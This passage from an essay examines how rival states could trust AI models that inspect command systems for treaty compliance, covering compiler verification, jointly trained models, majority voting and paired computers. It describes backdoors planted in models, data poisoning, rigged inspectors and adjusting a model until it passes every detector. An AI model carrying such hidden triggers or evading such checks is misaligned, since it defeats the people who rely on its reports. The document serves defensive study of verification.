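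In the 2000s, David Wheeler worked out an answer called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A supplies the compiler and its source code. B translates that source with an unrelated compiler of its own. The resulting compiler should do the same job as A's, although its machine instructions will differ because a different compiler produced them. B then uses this new compiler to translate the same source again. If A's compiler has no hidden trick and always translates the same source in the same way, the second result should match A's compiler exactly. A hidden trick would show up as a difference, unless B's original compiler contained the same trick.

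This method suits rival states because an American and a Chinese compiler are unlikely to share a secret flaw. In 2019, Brotz listed comparing compiled software with its source among the tasks that still needed research, and the method fills part of that gap. The method proves only that the machine's instructions match the source, so people still have to check that the source is sound.

### Behaviour planted in a model

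A model's weights are harder to check than a program because they have no readable source code. Someone who controls the training can make a model behave normally except in rare circumstances. For example, an inspecting model might ignore a violation whenever its input contained a certain signal.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, a dishonest builder can plant hidden behaviour that no practical amount of questioning will reveal. In some simple kinds of model, even an examiner with all the weights and training data has no practical way to find it. This second result does not cover the large language models that an inspector would use, but it is still a good reason not to accept a model just because both states have studied its weights and found nothing.

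Experiments on language models are more encouraging, though they offer no guarantee. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted hidden behaviour in models and found that ordinary safety training often failed to remove it. A few months later, the company reported that fairly simple measurements of the models' internal activity could predict when they were about to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to find out what was wrong with a model. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, failed. In February 2026 Microsoft released a scanner for models with public weights, but warned that it worked best on planted behaviour that always produced the same output.

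Researchers planted the behaviour in all these tests, and they were not trying as hard to hide it as an intelligence agency would. A hostile state could also run every published detector on its own model and keep adjusting the model until it passed. Examining the weights is still worth doing, but the two states would also need some control over how the model was made.

### Training the inspector together

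The two states could apply Wheeler's idea to training. They would agree on the code, the data and its order, and choose any random numbers jointly. Each would then train the model on its own computers, and they would compare hashes of the finished weights. If the hashes matched, neither state could have secretly altered the model during training.

Rounding differences between runs make it hard to repeat a computation exactly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a prototype that overcame this problem when checking a finished model's answers. Training involves far more steps, and a single rounding difference early on could change every weight by the end.

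The data would be the weak point. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a simple, harmless behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights, even among millions of other training documents. If A slipped such documents into the agreed collection, both states would reproduce the flaw and their hashes would match. They could reduce the risk by using a smaller collection that both could search thoroughly, but a model trained on less data would probably be worse at judging unfamiliar code.

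### Five inspectors and a vote

Instead of trusting one model, the states could use five and accept whatever answer at least three of them gave. If each is wrong with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The terms cover the cases where exactly three, four and five answers are wrong. If each model is wrong 5 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.12 percent of the time, or about once in 860 cases.

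Models from different companies do not make independent errors, because they learn from much the same public text and sometimes from one another's outputs. If an old military programming language rarely appears in that text, all five may misread code written in it. In this table, each model is still wrong 5 percent of the time, but some of those errors occur in cases that all five get wrong.

| Cases in which all five fail together | Error rate of the majority |
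|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% |

The majority's error rate soon becomes little more than the rate of shared failures, and adding more models of the same kind would not lower it. The states would do better to use models with different training data or include conventional programs that check the code in another way.

Deliberate rigging weakens the vote further. Suppose A builds two of the five inspectors, B builds two and a neutral country builds one. If A rigs its two to report no violation every time, the other three must all catch a real violation, which happens about 86 percent of the time if they are independent. B could also rig its two to raise the alarm every time. If both states cheated, their votes would cancel out and the neutral country's model would decide every case, so both sides' spies would know to attack that model.

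Voting also doesn't stop leaks, since one leaky model is enough to cause one. So the machine should release only the majority's answer, not all five votes, which could carry up to five bits of information.

### Two computers that must agree

A third design could work even if the states never trust the same chip. Each brings a computer that it trusts, and both computers run the same inspecting model on the same files inside a sealed room. A simple device releases the answer only if both computers give the same one. A rigged computer could block a result, but a false result would be released only if the other computer gave the same false answer.

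Nuclear researchers have similarly divided the job of supplying an instrument between the two sides. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes an information barrier for which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret measurement and the inspecting state supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also brings its own display.

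B's computer would have to process A's secrets, so it could never leave the room with its memory intact, and A would need to monitor everything that came out. Neither state needs to trust the fast AI chips. B can give them the inputs but withhold the answer A claimed, so a rigged chip could not copy it. A small, simple device that B trusts can then compare the chips' answer with A's.

Rounding would cause some accidental mismatches, but B could also cause one on purpose to signal something its computer had found in A's files. If mismatches exceeded an agreed limit, the states could use a neutral third computer.

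Running a model on two computers and comparing their answers guards against rigged hardware, but not against a rigged model, because both computers would give the same false answer. Joint training guards against secret changes to the weights, and a vote among several models guards against one bad model. The most convincing arrangement would probably combine all three methods, using two or three models, each jointly trained on different data and run on a pair of computers. This would be expensive, but it would cost much less than a missile force.

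### Trying it out before a treaty

States could test these designs together long before they agreed to use them. The best precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976 and included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. They studied how countries could pool seismic records to detect nuclear tests, and ran worldwide trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. Daley notes that many of the ideas they tested went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

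American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. The Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero* calls this Joint Verification Experiment the first demonstration of a technical information barrier to protect warhead designs.

Trials helped to show what the instruments could do, but the treaty also needed governments' support. The nuclear test ban treaty has a network of about 300 sensor stations, but it still has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not.

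For AI, the two states could start with invented command systems. Each would write some that always require human approval and some with a hidden bypass, and both would count how many bypasses the inspector caught and how many false alarms it raised. To be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate was below 1 in 100, they would need the inspector to check about 300 systems without a bypass and raise no alarms. The states could then try to rig inspectors and challenge each other to find the fault, though each would save its best methods for real use.

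The people involved, as well as the machines, would need practice. In 2010 and 2011 the United States and Britain rehearsed dismantling a warhead, with participants playing host and inspector. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confidence in the process was easy to disrupt, even between close allies.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. An AI inspector could likewise start with lower-stakes questions, such as whether a civilian data center had run only the programs its owner declared.

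Daley warns that an AI version of the Group of Scientific Experts could not take two decades, as the original did, and suggests short rounds of testing that might begin unofficially. Seismologists could keep the same instruments for years, and earthquakes gave them constant practice. But states would have to replace an AI inspector's model fairly often to keep up with the systems it inspected, and each new model would need new trials.
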